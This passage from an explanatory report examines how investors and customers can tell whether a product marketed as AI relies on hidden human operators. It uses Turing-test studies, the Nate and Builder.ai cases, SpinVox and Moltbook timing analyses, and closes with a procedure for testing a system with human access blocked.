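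One of the operator's mistakes may have made the robot more convincing. When a participant said they were about to direct the robot to a new area, the operator chose "Sorry, I don't understand your request", although the team's script probably called for the robot to ask where to clean. The participant simply tried again. People who have used voice assistants expect this sort of failure, so an operator who is confused or short of time can always fall back on it.

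The researchers also talked to each other in front of the participant, to whom it looked like someone fixing a faulty machine. When the robot stalled, the researcher beside it remarked that it seemed to have a problem. The operator typed "I have a problem", and the robot said it aloud. After adjusting the speaker on top of the robot, the researcher said they would tell it to clean "in front of you", which let the operator know what command was coming.

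A company's presenter could do the same at a product demonstration. Remarks such as "let's give it a moment" or "I'll ask it again" may be innocent, but they could also be cues to an operator, and a visitor who watches only the machine would miss them. It is safer for the visitor to give the instructions while the company's staff stay silent or leave.

### Can people tell who is answering?

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge tries to tell a person from a machine by conversation alone. Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* describes a 1991 contest in which judges questioned six programs and two hidden people. The programs were poor and computer experts could easily spot them, yet judges mistook a program for a person eight times. Three times, judges mistook one of the people, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer. One judge reasoned that no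 human would know so much about Shakespeare. Like Malhotra's participants, this judge took remarkable competence as evidence of a machine.

Language models have since made the judge's task much harder. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who first circulated their results in 2025 and published them in a journal in 2026. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, each judge in the main version of the test exchanged text messages with two hidden participants at once. With the right prompts, models passed as human at least as often as real people did.

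Judges also did badly with text in later experiments in other settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected Finnish language and culture to give a model away, but in 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three judges undecided. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents chatted in groups, then tried to pick out the humans. The human participants found about 66% of the real people, but half of those they labelled human were AI agents.

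Judges did better with speech, correctly classifying 73% of spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026), including 84% of those with a machine and 70% of those between two people. Nine AI models did worse than the human judges, averaging 45%, and the best reached only 63%.

None of these experiments matches the verifier's problem exactly. The models in Jones and Bergen's experiments were told to seem human, whereas a hidden operator wants to seem like a machine. A commercial AI product usually doesn't try to hide what it is, so an operator has to imitate its habits. In the Turing Hotel chats, for example, the AI agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. Dahlbäck and colleagues needed a large store of prepared text to sound like a machine, but an operator today could type a few words and have a language model write the reply. A reader looking for signs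 of a human writer in the wording would then find none, even though a person had decided what to say.

### What a user's impression is worth

Some people are harder to fool. Munteanu and Boldea (2000) built a tool for simulating spoken dialogue systems, and Pettersson and Wik report that the computer-science students who tried it were "very suspicious about the system". The students presumably knew what speech software of the time could do. But their suspicion doesn't show that they could detect a hidden operator, because they might also have doubted a genuine program that worked unusually well.

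People can treat a system as a machine even when they know a person is operating it. In a 1993 experiment by Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander, participants knew that a person was playing a software agent called Turvy. They still spoke more curtly to Turvy than to the researcher helping them, and referred to Turvy and its operator as two separate beings.

The recent experiments give a rough idea of how much an impression should count. Suppose a verifier thinks a telephone service is equally likely to use a person or a machine, then listens to a call and decides that it was a machine. If the verifier is as accurate as the judges of spoken dialogues, the chance that a person was answering falls from 50% to about 26%. This is some evidence but far from proof, and the verdict would be less reliable if an operator spoke through a synthesiser. With text, a verdict as accurate as the Finnish judges'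 would lower the chance only to about 48%. Customers' testimony that a chat service "felt like AI" or felt human is therefore close to worthless as evidence of whether it is autonomous.

Laboratory results may make hidden operators look easier or harder to catch than they are. The operators were mostly researchers and students, and nobody paid them to fool an investigator. A company with a large contract at stake can rehearse for longer, hire better operators and refuse awkward requests. On the other hand, the participants had come to finish a task, usually within an hour, and had no reason to test whether a person was operating the system.

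Scale also makes hidden operators harder for a company to conceal. A laboratory has to fool a few dozen people, one at a time, while a company may have to keep up the pretence through thousands of tasks a day for years. Its operators may be undetectable in any single conversation, but the company still has to recruit, schedule and pay them.

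## Checking a company's records: staff, costs and volume of work

Hidden operators usually leave traces in payrolls, suppliers' invoices and internal logs, which investors and large customers can often see. The shopping app Nate is a useful case because its investors asked sensible questions and still lost their money.

### What Nate's investors could have checked

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app offered to buy goods from any online shop with a single tap, filling in the size, address and payment details by itself. US authorities allege that Saniger raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI placed the orders, while contractors, mainly in the Philippines, typed in nearly all of them. The main sources are the SEC's *Complaint* (2025) and the criminal indictment summary from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial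 Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Both contain only allegations, and Saniger pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

In early 2020, an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often "a human needs to get involved". He replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. The fund invested $4 million five weeks after the exchange. The wording of Saniger's reply was a warning, because it set aside problems such as declined cards and assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world", so it wasn't a count of real orders. Before investing, the fund could have asked for a list of every order from the previous month, showing which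 person or program had submitted each one to the shop.

Saniger told another fund that the average order took only 10 seconds. The fund could have checked this by comparing the time each customer tapped the button, as recorded in Nate's log, with the time on the shop's confirmation email, which Nate didn't write. In 2022 The Information, a technology news site, reported that shops sometimes received orders hours after the tap.

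On 11 June 2021, an employee working on automation told Saniger in a Slack message that Nate's automation rate was "essentially zero". That same month, Nate closed a second funding round worth about $34 million. A private interview with that employee might have revealed this. But the SEC alleges that Saniger had told the automation engineers not to report their progress to other staff, so an investor who interviewed the marketing team would have heard a false account from people who probably believed it.

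Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to this "automation rate dashboard" and falsely justified the secrecy by calling the data a "trade secret". An investor could have asked to see the dashboard live and to trace some of that day's orders to check the rate. Investors who don't know whether a company has such a dashboard can ask how its engineers tell that the automation is improving, because a team building automation needs some way to measure progress.

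Test purchases didn't help the investors, because Nate was ready for them. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations so that every purchase went through, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders they placed later. Gizmodo's *CEO Faces Fraud Charge After AI Shopping App Allegedly Found Using Humans* quotes The Information's account of one such order, for a pair of jeans, which Saniger flagged to colleagues in a dedicated Slack channel. An investor could have avoided the list by ordering through a friend whose name, email address and card Nate had never seen. The order log should also show whether investors' purchases went through faster than everyone else's, and the access log would show which employees were working in the ordering system during the demonstrations.

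In October 2021 a tropical storm hit the Philippines and Nate fell behind on customers' purchases. PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025) quotes the indictment as alleging that Saniger had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded* reports that he also had investors' orders put first, so investors were unlikely to notice the delay. An investor considering Nate's next funding round could have compared daily completion times with the dates of storms, power cuts and public holidays in the countries where its contractors worked. A new contract with a Romanian call centre would also have been hard to explain if software was doing the work.

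From that autumn, Nate did automate a significant share of its orders, but with "bots", simple programs that could buy only from websites they had been trained on. The orders that bots completed alone were autonomous, but Nate had told investors that its AI could shop anywhere, as a person does. DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025) explains that Nate had presented AI as the more scalable and profitable technology, since bots are costly and shops easily detect them. Counting workers can't reveal that a company used bots instead of AI, because neither needs workers. Investors could have tested for this by picking fifty shops themselves, including some obscure ones, for Nate's system to buy from.

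### Counting the workers

A simple calculation gives the number of people a company would need if they were secretly doing the work:

Workers needed = tasks per day × manual share × minutes per task ÷ productive minutes per worker

Suppose an app like Nate handles 10,000 orders a day, the capacity that Saniger allegedly pitched to investors, and a person takes 3 minutes to enter each order. A worker with 6 productive hours a day can enter 120 orders, so the app needs 84 workers if people enter every order and 9 if they enter only 10%.

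These workers should appear in several records. The table assumes that orders arrive seven days a week, and that each person works five eight-hour shifts a week and costs the company $5 an hour.

| | All orders manual | 10% manual |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on shift each day | 84 | 9 |
| People on the payroll or suppliers' invoices | 118 | 13 |
| Accounts in the ordering software | About 118 | About 13 |
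| Labour cost per day | $3,360 | $360 |
| Labour cost per order | 34 cents | 4 cents |

Payroll records often leave out the people who secretly assist an AI system. Morris's *Coatue-Backed Shopping Startup Lays Off 20% of Staff After Exaggerating Tech Capabilities* reports that Nate laid off at least 30 people, a fifth of its staff. That implies about 150 employees, a plausible number for a technology start-up. But prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors were working in the Philippine call centre, and their pay would have appeared in invoices rather than salaries.

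Software accounts are a useful check on claimed staff numbers because each operator normally needs a login, and many suppliers charge for each user, or "seat". A company that claims to need 13 people but pays for 118 seats in its ordering tool should be able to explain the difference. A low number of seats is weaker evidence of a small staff, since workers on different shifts can share a login.

A healthy profit margin is not evidence of automation when wages are low. Nate charged customers $1 per transaction, so with labour at 34 cents an order, it could have done all the work by hand and still covered its labour costs. At $20 an hour, the same work would cost $1.34 an order and lose money. The trend in cost per order can be more informative, because the labour cost of manual work stays roughly constant per order as a company grows, while the cost of software per order usually falls.

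An investor can also start from the number of workers and calculate the most orders they could enter, which can help an honest company. Fifty contractors with 360 productive minutes each have time for 6,000 three-minute orders, so they can't be entering more than 60% of the 10,000. But the time per order is an assumption, and if practised workers with good tools needed only one minute, which is possible, the same fifty people could enter all 10,000. An investor should therefore use the fastest time a person could plausibly manage when trying to rule out hidden labour, and the slowest when trying to show that a company has more workers than its account explains.

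A sudden change in volume gives a better estimate because it separates order entry from the staff's other work. In late 2021 Nate offered new customers $50 to spend, and orders surged until the promotion ended around Christmas. Suppose a similar promotion doubles an app's orders from 70,000 a week to 140,000. If people enter every order and each takes 3 minutes, the contractors have to work another 3,500 hours that week. If their hours rise by only 350, people are probably entering about 10% of the orders. This method fails if the contractors were idle before the surge, or if their supplier bills a fixed monthly fee regardless of hours worked. In those cases completion times are a better guide, since orders queue up when workers are overloaded.

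### Checking the machine's side

If software does the work, it should leave records. A company that rents a model from an AI developer usually pays by the amount of text or images processed, so its bill should rise roughly in line with its orders. Suppose engineers say that each automated order costs 5 cents in model fees. At 10,000 orders a day, the monthly bill should be about $15,000. If it is only $1,500, then either the model handles about a tenth of the orders or the engineers' figure is wrong. A company that runs models on its own hardware has no such bill, but its compute logs should show more activity at the hours when customers place more orders.

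A small computing bill can have an innocent explanation, such as a switch to a cheaper model, or to ordinary code for routine cases. Checking the bill could also have helped expose Nate's bots, which would probably have used much less computing power than neural networks reading every page.

A large bill for model use is limited evidence of autonomy, because human operators may use the model themselves. For example, they may have it draft a reply that they then correct, which costs about as much as letting it work alone. A company could also run a model on every order and discard the results. It is therefore worth asking for logs that link each order to the model's output and the action taken. If the model chose a medium shirt but the shop received an order for a large, someone or something changed the order.

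### What to ask for, and what a refusal may mean

It makes sense to start with records that the company created for its own use, which are harder to fake than a presentation, and to leave interviews until the records have suggested questions. A reasonable order is:

1. **Every task from one month.** The investor picks the month after the company has agreed to share the data. The list should give start and finish times, and the person or program responsible for each step. The company can fairly remove customers' names. If it has no such list, it should explain how it calculated its automation rate.
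2. **All payments to suppliers, checked against bank statements.** A company may want to hide these from a fund that also backs a competitor, but it could still let an independent accountant examine them. If it refuses that too, it may be hiding a supplier.
3. **Contracts and invoices for outside labour.** These should include any supplier whose business isn't clear. Prices may be confidential, but the investor mainly needs the hours, the number of people and a description of their work.
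4. **Accounts that can change or complete a task.** Security staff may reasonably withhold names. A count by employer and country, with the dates of last use, is enough.
5. **Model bills and compute logs.** The choice of model and the instructions given to it can be real trade secrets. Monthly totals reveal much less, so a refusal to share even those is more suspicious.
6. **The internal automation dashboard, shown live.** The investor should trace several of its figures back to the list of tasks.
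7. **Private interviews.** The most useful people are the engineer in charge of automation, the manager who schedules contractors, and someone who has recently left. Former employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, which the company can waive. If the founder insists on attending every interview, the answers are worth much less.

Although companies have good reason to hide how their software works, trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide how often people help it, because a competitor would learn almost nothing about the code from the number of orders that a person touched. That number may still be commercially sensitive, so a company might refuse to publish it, but an investor can sign a confidentiality agreement to see it.

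A single refusal isn't strong evidence of deception, because young companies keep poor records and have cautious lawyers. A company that refuses one request but offers another way to answer the question is acting as an honest company would. Refusals are worrying when a company freely shares its code, finances and customer list but turns down every request that would reveal who does the work.

A customer has less leverage than an investor and may never see the company's financial accounts. But a large customer can make receiving the task list and the count of accounts a condition of the contract, and ask for both again each year.

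### Builder.ai and the opposite error

Headcount can be misleading evidence that people are secretly doing an AI's work. The collapse of the London company Builder.ai in 2025 set off a rumour that 700 engineers had posed as its AI. The company did use hundreds of outsourced developers, so anyone who compared its marketing with its suppliers' invoices might have concluded that the rumour was true.

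But Builder.ai openly used those developers to build customers' apps. In the company's 2021 pitch, its AI, Natasha, promised that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's app. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Builder.ai was working on more than 500 client apps in 2024, so its 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers come to one or two per app. That is a plausible number for a business that openly sells custom software, but it doesn't show whether Natasha's separate code generator worked. Bills for GPT and Claude, the models behind the generator, and records of which code it wrote would have been much better evidence.

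The Pragmatic Engineer also argues that the alleged fraud would have made no sense. Developers writing code by hand would take 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request, so users would stop believing they were dealing with a machine. If the company pushed the developers to be faster, they would use a language model, and then the company might as well connect customers to the model directly. This argument is persuasive for writing code in 2024, but less so for earlier years or for tasks that models do badly.

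An older accusation against the same company has better support. In August 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, relied on human engineers for work it credited to AI. The company was already calling its method "Human-assisted AI", according to The Next Web's *This startup's 'AI' to build your apps* (2019). Inc42's *AI-Driven Or Sham* adds that employees and documents indicated the company had begun developing AI only two months earlier and had few senior staff with the relevant expertise. An investor can check for this by comparing when a company hired its AI engineers with when it first claimed to use AI. Hiring such engineers proves little by itself, since Nate also had a team of data scientists.

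The 2019 report probably made the 2025 rumour more believable, but the two concern different products, years apart. The evidence for the main statements about Builder.ai varies a great deal:

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It overstated its sales | The Financial Times reported, from people familiar with the accounts, that the company cut its 2024 revenue figure from $220 million to about $55 million |
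| It exaggerated its AI in 2019 | The Wall Street Journal interviewed staff and saw documents |
| It had a working code generator by 2024 | Former engineers described it, and company videos show it running |
| 700 engineers posed as its AI | A post on X, which others repeated |

Repetition made the last statement look well supported. IBTimes UK's *Builder.ai Collapses* reported it based on a LinkedIn post by someone at another company. In September 2025, three months after The Pragmatic Engineer's retraction, the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (2025), still stated as fact that the company "actually used human labor". An investor who found the story in both places might have counted them as independent sources. ITPro's *The latest example of FOMO investing* was more careful, noting that the company strongly disputed the accusation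 and that there was little evidence for it.

The legal and insolvency records reported so far don't support the rumour either. Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025) reported that US prosecutors asked the company for its accounting policies and a list of customers, which suggests that they were investigating its sales. BusinessCloud reported that the company's US bankruptcy filing lists more than 200 creditors, but that list doesn't show who wrote the code. BusinessCloud later amended its article to include founder Sachin Dev Duggal's denial that Natasha had little or no automation. No charges from the US investigation had been reported when Laffaz's *India’s ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* covered a separate money-laundering case against Duggal in India.

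### Workers the records can miss

A company's records can show no sign of human workers because a supplier employs them. The invoice may be for "automated order processing" at 40 cents an order, and the company may sincerely believe it has bought software. (Presto first sold restaurants a voice system that ran on another firm's technology.) The price is a clue, since 40 cents is close to the cost of manual entry in the earlier example and far above the 5 cents for model time, but a supplier of real software can also charge a large mark-up. The investor needs the same records from the supplier, which usually has no duty to provide them unless the company's contract includes a right to inspect.

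Staff who secretly do the AI's work alongside another job are harder to find. A customer-support team needs access to orders and grows with sales, so nothing in the payroll would look odd if its members also completed purchases. Activity logs can separate the two kinds of work. Builder.ai had a similar system for catching contractors who billed for eight hours but had been active in its programming software for less. An investor could compare the support team's hours with the number of customer enquiries it answered and ask what else the team was doing.

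Labour accounting is least likely to reveal hidden human work when a company is small, which is when many investors make their decision. If a company receives 100 orders a day and each takes 3 minutes, one person can process them all by hand in five hours. A founder could do this alongside other duties without appearing on any invoice. When the first funds invested in Nate in spring 2020, only certain users could place orders because it had not yet launched to the general public, so a count of its workers might have shown nothing unusual. At that stage, the log of individual orders and a private talk with an engineer would have been more useful than the accounts.

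## Detecting human work from outside: timing, load and errors

A customer who can't inspect a company's records can still measure how its product behaves. The most useful measurements check whether the product does something people could not, such as writing a long reply in a few seconds. Each one rules out only certain kinds of human help, so it helps to decide beforehand which kind to test for.

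### Response time

Suppose a chat service returns a 120-word reply in 5 seconds. A person typing 60 words a minute would need two minutes, so nobody typed this reply live. But a person may have approved it with a click, chosen it from a menu or written it the day before.

A fast answer can rule out more human help when the input is long. Reading a 5,000-word contract takes about 20 minutes, so if the service takes ten seconds or less to list all the clauses that contradict each other, nobody read the contract first. Someone could still have approved the list without reading it.

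Some comments are posted far too close together for anyone to have typed them live. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) examines eudaemon_0, an account on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, that once posted two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a millisecond apart. This rules out only live typing, because software that releases a batch of prepared comments would produce the same timestamps.

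*aCAPTCHA* (2026) uses speed as an entry test, with challenges that an AI agent can solve within a time limit and an unaided person can't. Passing shows that a machine is present, but a person may still be directing it. Failing is ambiguous too. Lewis notes that Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a check meant to confirm that it was an AI, and later reinstated it.

Slow replies are weaker evidence of a human than fast replies are of a machine, because queues, retries and long computations can also slow machines down. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) measured the time to first comment on Moltbook posts. Of the posts that received a comment, 80.6% got their first within five minutes, and 7.5% got it after more than a day. The paper calls the slow group "organic", but an agent that came across an old post would comment just as late.

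A company can also hide its operators' delays by holding back every reply for, say, two minutes. A customer who suspects this can ask the company to switch off the added delay during a test.

### Many requests at once

An operator can usually handle only one task at a time, so a burst of requests should make a human team fall behind. Suppose 200 requests arrive together and each takes a person 3 minutes. Ten operators would need an hour to answer them all, and the replies would come back about ten at a time. If all 200 replies arrive within 4 minutes, the company would have needed 200 people free at once, which is implausible for most services.

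A queue doesn't prove human work, because software also slows down when it runs out of processors, and many providers limit how many requests a customer can send. A fast response to a burst of requests doesn't rule out light supervision either, since one person could approve 200 drafts in bulk.

The company might also suspend human checks when it is busy, so it helps to compare accuracy as well as speed. If 2% of replies are wrong on a quiet day and 12% are wrong during a burst of requests, the company probably ran short of something, perhaps reviewers' time or capacity on a larger and better model. A burst can look like an attack and may breach the provider's terms, so the contract should permit it without naming the date.

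### Nights and holidays

Sending the same few requests every hour for several weeks shows whether a service's response times follow a work schedule. If replies slow down every night in Manila, the operators may be there, or the servers may be overloaded, because night in Manila is daytime in New York, when American customers are busiest. Testing on a public holiday in the Philippines that is a normal working day in the United States separates the two explanations. The Philippine storm behind Nate's backlog could have served the same purpose.

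The tester should pick the holidays in advance. Someone who searches the calendars of twenty countries after noticing a slow day will probably find a match by chance.

Steady service at all hours rules out a small team without night cover, but not a team that works in shifts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) describes a Moltbook account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or once every 3.4 minutes on average. Cha and Kim treat this volume as evidence of automation but warn that they can't verify that every account is non-human. Four people working in shifts could keep up that rate with short posts, though there is no obvious reason for anyone to pay them to do it.

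### Repeated requests and kinds of error

The BBC tested SpinVox by repetition, and one voicemail produced five different texts. Tech Monitor adds that the reporter deliberately stumbled and used difficult words. As noted earlier, varying answers are now weaker evidence of human work. Identical replies don't show that a machine is working alone either, because a person can paste a template and software can store an answer that a person wrote.

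Repeating a request is still useful if the answers vary in a pattern. Suppose a customer sends 100 copies of a borderline refund request over two weeks, and the service approves most of them in the morning and refuses most at night. Different people may be making the decisions. A new version of the model would be more likely to cause a single lasting change.

Tests of ability quickly become outdated. A manager at Vlingo, another speech-recognition firm, told Tech Monitor that reciting the alphabet backwards would expose human transcribers, since "no automated speech system is going to get that". This was a reasonable test in 2009, but a correct transcription would be little evidence of human work today.

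Errors are better evidence of human work when they contain information that the machine couldn't have had. The BBC's *Spinvox, we stand by our story* (2009) describes an American, Jason Sewell, whose phone company used SpinVox. His mother-in-law left a voicemail asking about the children, but the text he received contained an unfamiliar phone number. A friend rang it and reported that the man who answered worked at a SpinVox contractor's call centre in Pakistan, where the staff hadn't been paid for two months. Sewell also had the audio, so he knew that the text didn't match what his mother-in-law had said. If the friend's account is right, a worker controlled the text of at least one message, but the account doesn't show how many other messages people wrote.

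Human-looking behaviour is weaker evidence. In December 2025, an Optimus robot at a Tesla event in Miami knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that some viewers thought a remote operator had just taken off a virtual-reality headset. The theory is plausible because people had apparently controlled Optimus robots remotely at an earlier event. But Tesla had also trained the robots with workers who wore such headsets, and software could have learned the gesture from them.

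### Li's timing study of Moltbook

Li's study of Moltbook is probably the most ambitious attempt to detect human influence from timing. Agents on the forum typically run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them on a regular schedule called a heartbeat. Each time it wakes, an agent reads the forum, may write something, and goes dormant again. Li puts the minimum interval at four hours, and took an uneven rhythm as a sign of human prompting.

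The study measures how uneven an account's posting intervals are with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Suppose one account posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, and another at intervals of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 hours. Both average 4 hours. The standard deviations are about 0.63 and 5.5 hours, so the coefficients are about 0.16 and 1.4.

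Li classed accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed. The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts over fourteen days, but only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for a score. Li classed 15.3% of those accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, as noted earlier.

However, an agent can score high without any human prompting. If a program posts at random times, the standard deviation of its intervals equals their mean, so it scores about 1. Even an agent that wakes exactly on schedule can look irregular if it sometimes chooses not to post. If it posts at each heartbeat with probability *p*, its score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time therefore scores 0.71, and an agent has to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats to count as autonomous.

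Lewis lists other innocent causes of irregular timing, such as replies to mentions, request limits, and a laptop shutting down. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) documents a case in which people altered the timing of posts without writing them. The researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes, but restarted some sessions by hand and sometimes changed the frequency.

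Scores from only a few posts are also unreliable. Five posts at random times would score below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which standard formula for the deviation one uses. Accounts with more posts would score that low less often, but some of Li's "autonomous" accounts may have scored below 0.5 by chance.

Regular timing can also mislead, because it shows only that the posting was automatic. Lewis argues that it can settle the question, since nobody is likely to post exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. But a person can write the posts and have a scheduler publish them, and an agent's owner may have configured it to spread spam or manipulation, as *When Agents Talk* points out. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which applies Li's idea to online markets, uses the more cautious term "automation-consistent behavior".

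Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same measure and drew the opposite conclusion. They looked at the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of a 40-day period and classed 99 as irregular, with scores of at least 0.7. They took the irregularity as a sign of automation, because the accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by idle gaps. One account acted 58,995 times, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. Li counted only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments, which explains some of the difference. Still, a high score can't identify a person if bursts of machine activity also produce high scores. The speed of these accounts is much better evidence of automation than their irregularity.

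### How well Li's checks hold up

Li didn't know how any of the accounts really operated, so the study relied on indirect checks. A language model looked for signs of human influence in the posts, such as advertising, and Li classified the owners' accounts on X by features such as having no followers. Neither was strongly associated with timing (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Li concludes that the signals capture different dimensions of behaviour. But if timing and content both tracked human influence well, they would tend to agree, so at least one is probably measuring something else.

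Li's main check was a natural experiment. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January 2026, for about 44 hours according to Li. When the site returned, all agents had lost their login credentials. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that came back early had irregular timing, and took this as confirmation that people were running them.

But a person had to reconnect every agent by hand, including any that had always written their own posts. An agent may have returned early only because its owner was paying attention.

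The shutdown could also have raised the scores directly. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for ten intervals has a score of 0, and adding one 44-hour gap raises it to 1.5. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap.

The dates are doubtful too. Li says the forum went down at 17:35 on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours. A return on 2 February would fit the 44 hours, but Lewis quotes Moltbook posts dated 1 February, when the forum would still have been down, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February.

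Li compares the 87.7% with 36.9% for irregular accounts in general, although the study's headline figure is 54.8%. The 36.9% figure matches an earlier version of the analysis, which covered ten days and required only three posts per account.

| Score | Ten days, at least three posts | Fourteen days, at least five posts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 2,069 (26.5%) | 1,510 (15.3%) |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,861 (36.6%) | 2,941 (29.9%) |
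| Above 1.0 | 2,877 (36.9%) | 5,387 (54.8%) |
| All classified accounts | 7,807 | 9,838 |

If Li classified the returning accounts by the newer method, the right comparison is with 54.8%, and the difference shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33. The autonomous share in the table also varies with the method, from 9.2% to 47.9% depending on the period Li studied.

The finding that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous agent is weaker than it sounds. In Li's detailed results, three of the six phenomena began with irregular accounts, one with a mixed account, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. If the four classifiable phenomena had started with randomly chosen accounts, of which 15.3% were autonomous, there would be a 51% chance that none of them began with an autonomous one.

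Li's 54.8% is the share of accounts with irregular timing, which could be far from the share that people were directing. Li may well still be right that people were behind much of what made Moltbook famous.

### Combining weak signals

Several weak signals can together make a strong case. Testers usually combine them using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an observation is if people do much of the work than if the machine works alone. When the signals are independent, the tester multiplies the prior odds by each ratio.

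Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 20% chance that people do much of a service's work, which is odds of 1 to 4. The tester then makes three observations (the percentages are invented):

| Observation | If people do much of the work | If the machine works alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies slow down at night in Manila | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A burst of requests causes a long queue | 80% | 20% | 4 |
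| Replies contain typing slips | 20% | 10% | 2 |

The ratios multiply to 24, so the odds become 24 to 4, or an 86% chance that people are involved.

But the slow nights and the queue may have the same cause. A company with too few servers would struggle both during the American working day and during a burst. Suppose that 80% of the machine-only services that slow down at those hours also develop queues. Then 16% of all machine-only services show both signs, instead of the 4% that independence would imply, compared with 48% of services where people do the work. The ratio for both signs together is therefore 3, so the queue adds no evidence. With the typing slips included, the odds are 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

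Both calculations used the same observations, but the first counted the shortage of servers as evidence twice. Signals with different causes, such as a delay on a Philippine holiday and a message that only a worker could have written, make better evidence. Ideally, the tester would get the percentages from services known to be automatic or human-run. Some could come from agents that researchers run themselves, like those in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*.

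### When people handle only the hard cases

Human work is hardest to detect from outside when a model drafts every reply and a person corrects the few that go wrong. SpinVox claimed to work roughly like this. The company's blogger told the BBC that the system automatically requested human help when needed, and that agents heard only the parts of a message that needed work. The reporter doubted this, because a person would struggle to guess a missing word like "garage" without hearing the words around it.

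If people correct 3% of replies, a customer who sends 50 ordinary requests has a 22% chance of getting no corrected replies. The average response time doesn't help much, because if each correction takes a minute, the average rises by less than two seconds. The corrections also remove some mistakes that might have shown where the software was failing.

A measure that covers a whole account can miss a single important post that a human prompted. Suppose a Moltbook agent posts every four hours for ten days, and its owner once prompts an extra post 90 minutes after a scheduled one. The account would score 0.09 on Li's measure, which makes it look clearly autonomous, even if newspapers quote the extra post.

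Sending difficult requests raises the chance of reaching a person. A customer could mix garbled recordings or contradictory instructions with easy requests of the same length and compare the delays. If answers to both kinds come back in two seconds, nobody is rewriting the hard ones. If the hard ones take a minute longer and the answers are good, a person may have helped, but many current models also spend longer on difficult problems.

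## Running a test that shuts out human helpers

A service that sends only its hardest cases to people is hard to catch by timing its replies. But if nobody can reach the system during a test, it has to handle those cases alone or fail them. A verifier can block human access by controlling where the system runs and what it connects to.

### The procedure

Suppose a company sells software that reads suppliers' invoices and enters them in a customer's accounts, and claims that people intervene in fewer than 1% of them. A customer could test the claim in seven steps:

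1. Write the claim down. Besides the details that any testable claim needs, it should say what result counts as a pass. Both sides agree to it before anyone picks the tasks.
2. Draw unseen tasks from the real population. Once the company has frozen the software, the customer picks at random from all the invoices that arrive in a given week. Old invoices are unsuitable if the company has already processed them, because it may have kept the right answers.
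3. Choose the setting, which can be the customer's own computers, the company's premises or the live service.
4. Close or record every channel to the outside. Channels include network cables, Wi-Fi, mobile modems, USB ports and anyone in the room with a keyboard. If the software needs a commercial language model, the customer can allow connections to that model's address alone and keep a copy of everything that passes.
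5. Forbid interventions or log them. If the test forbids them, a request for help counts as a failed task. If it allows them, the log should record who acted, when, and what changed.
6. Run every task once. The customer keeps its own count of the invoices it released, so that none can disappear from the results, and records any restart.
7. Inspect the logs. The customer matches each invoice to an output, and asks about any login, connection or long pause that the software doesn't explain.

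The company could have a person answering at any address the system is allowed to contact. Each allowed address should therefore belong to a supplier that the customer can check independently.

### Three places to run the test

| Setting | What it can show | Main weakness | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own hardware | Whether the software can do the tasks without people | The company may refuse to hand over its software | Suitable computers, and engineers to install the system |
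| The vendor's site, under inspection | The same, if the inspectors find every channel | The vendor knows the building and usually the date | Inspectors' time and travel, and disruption to the vendor |
| The live service, through accounts the vendor can't recognise | How the company treats ordinary customers | The verifier can't close any channel | Fees, purchases and the work of setting up believable accounts |

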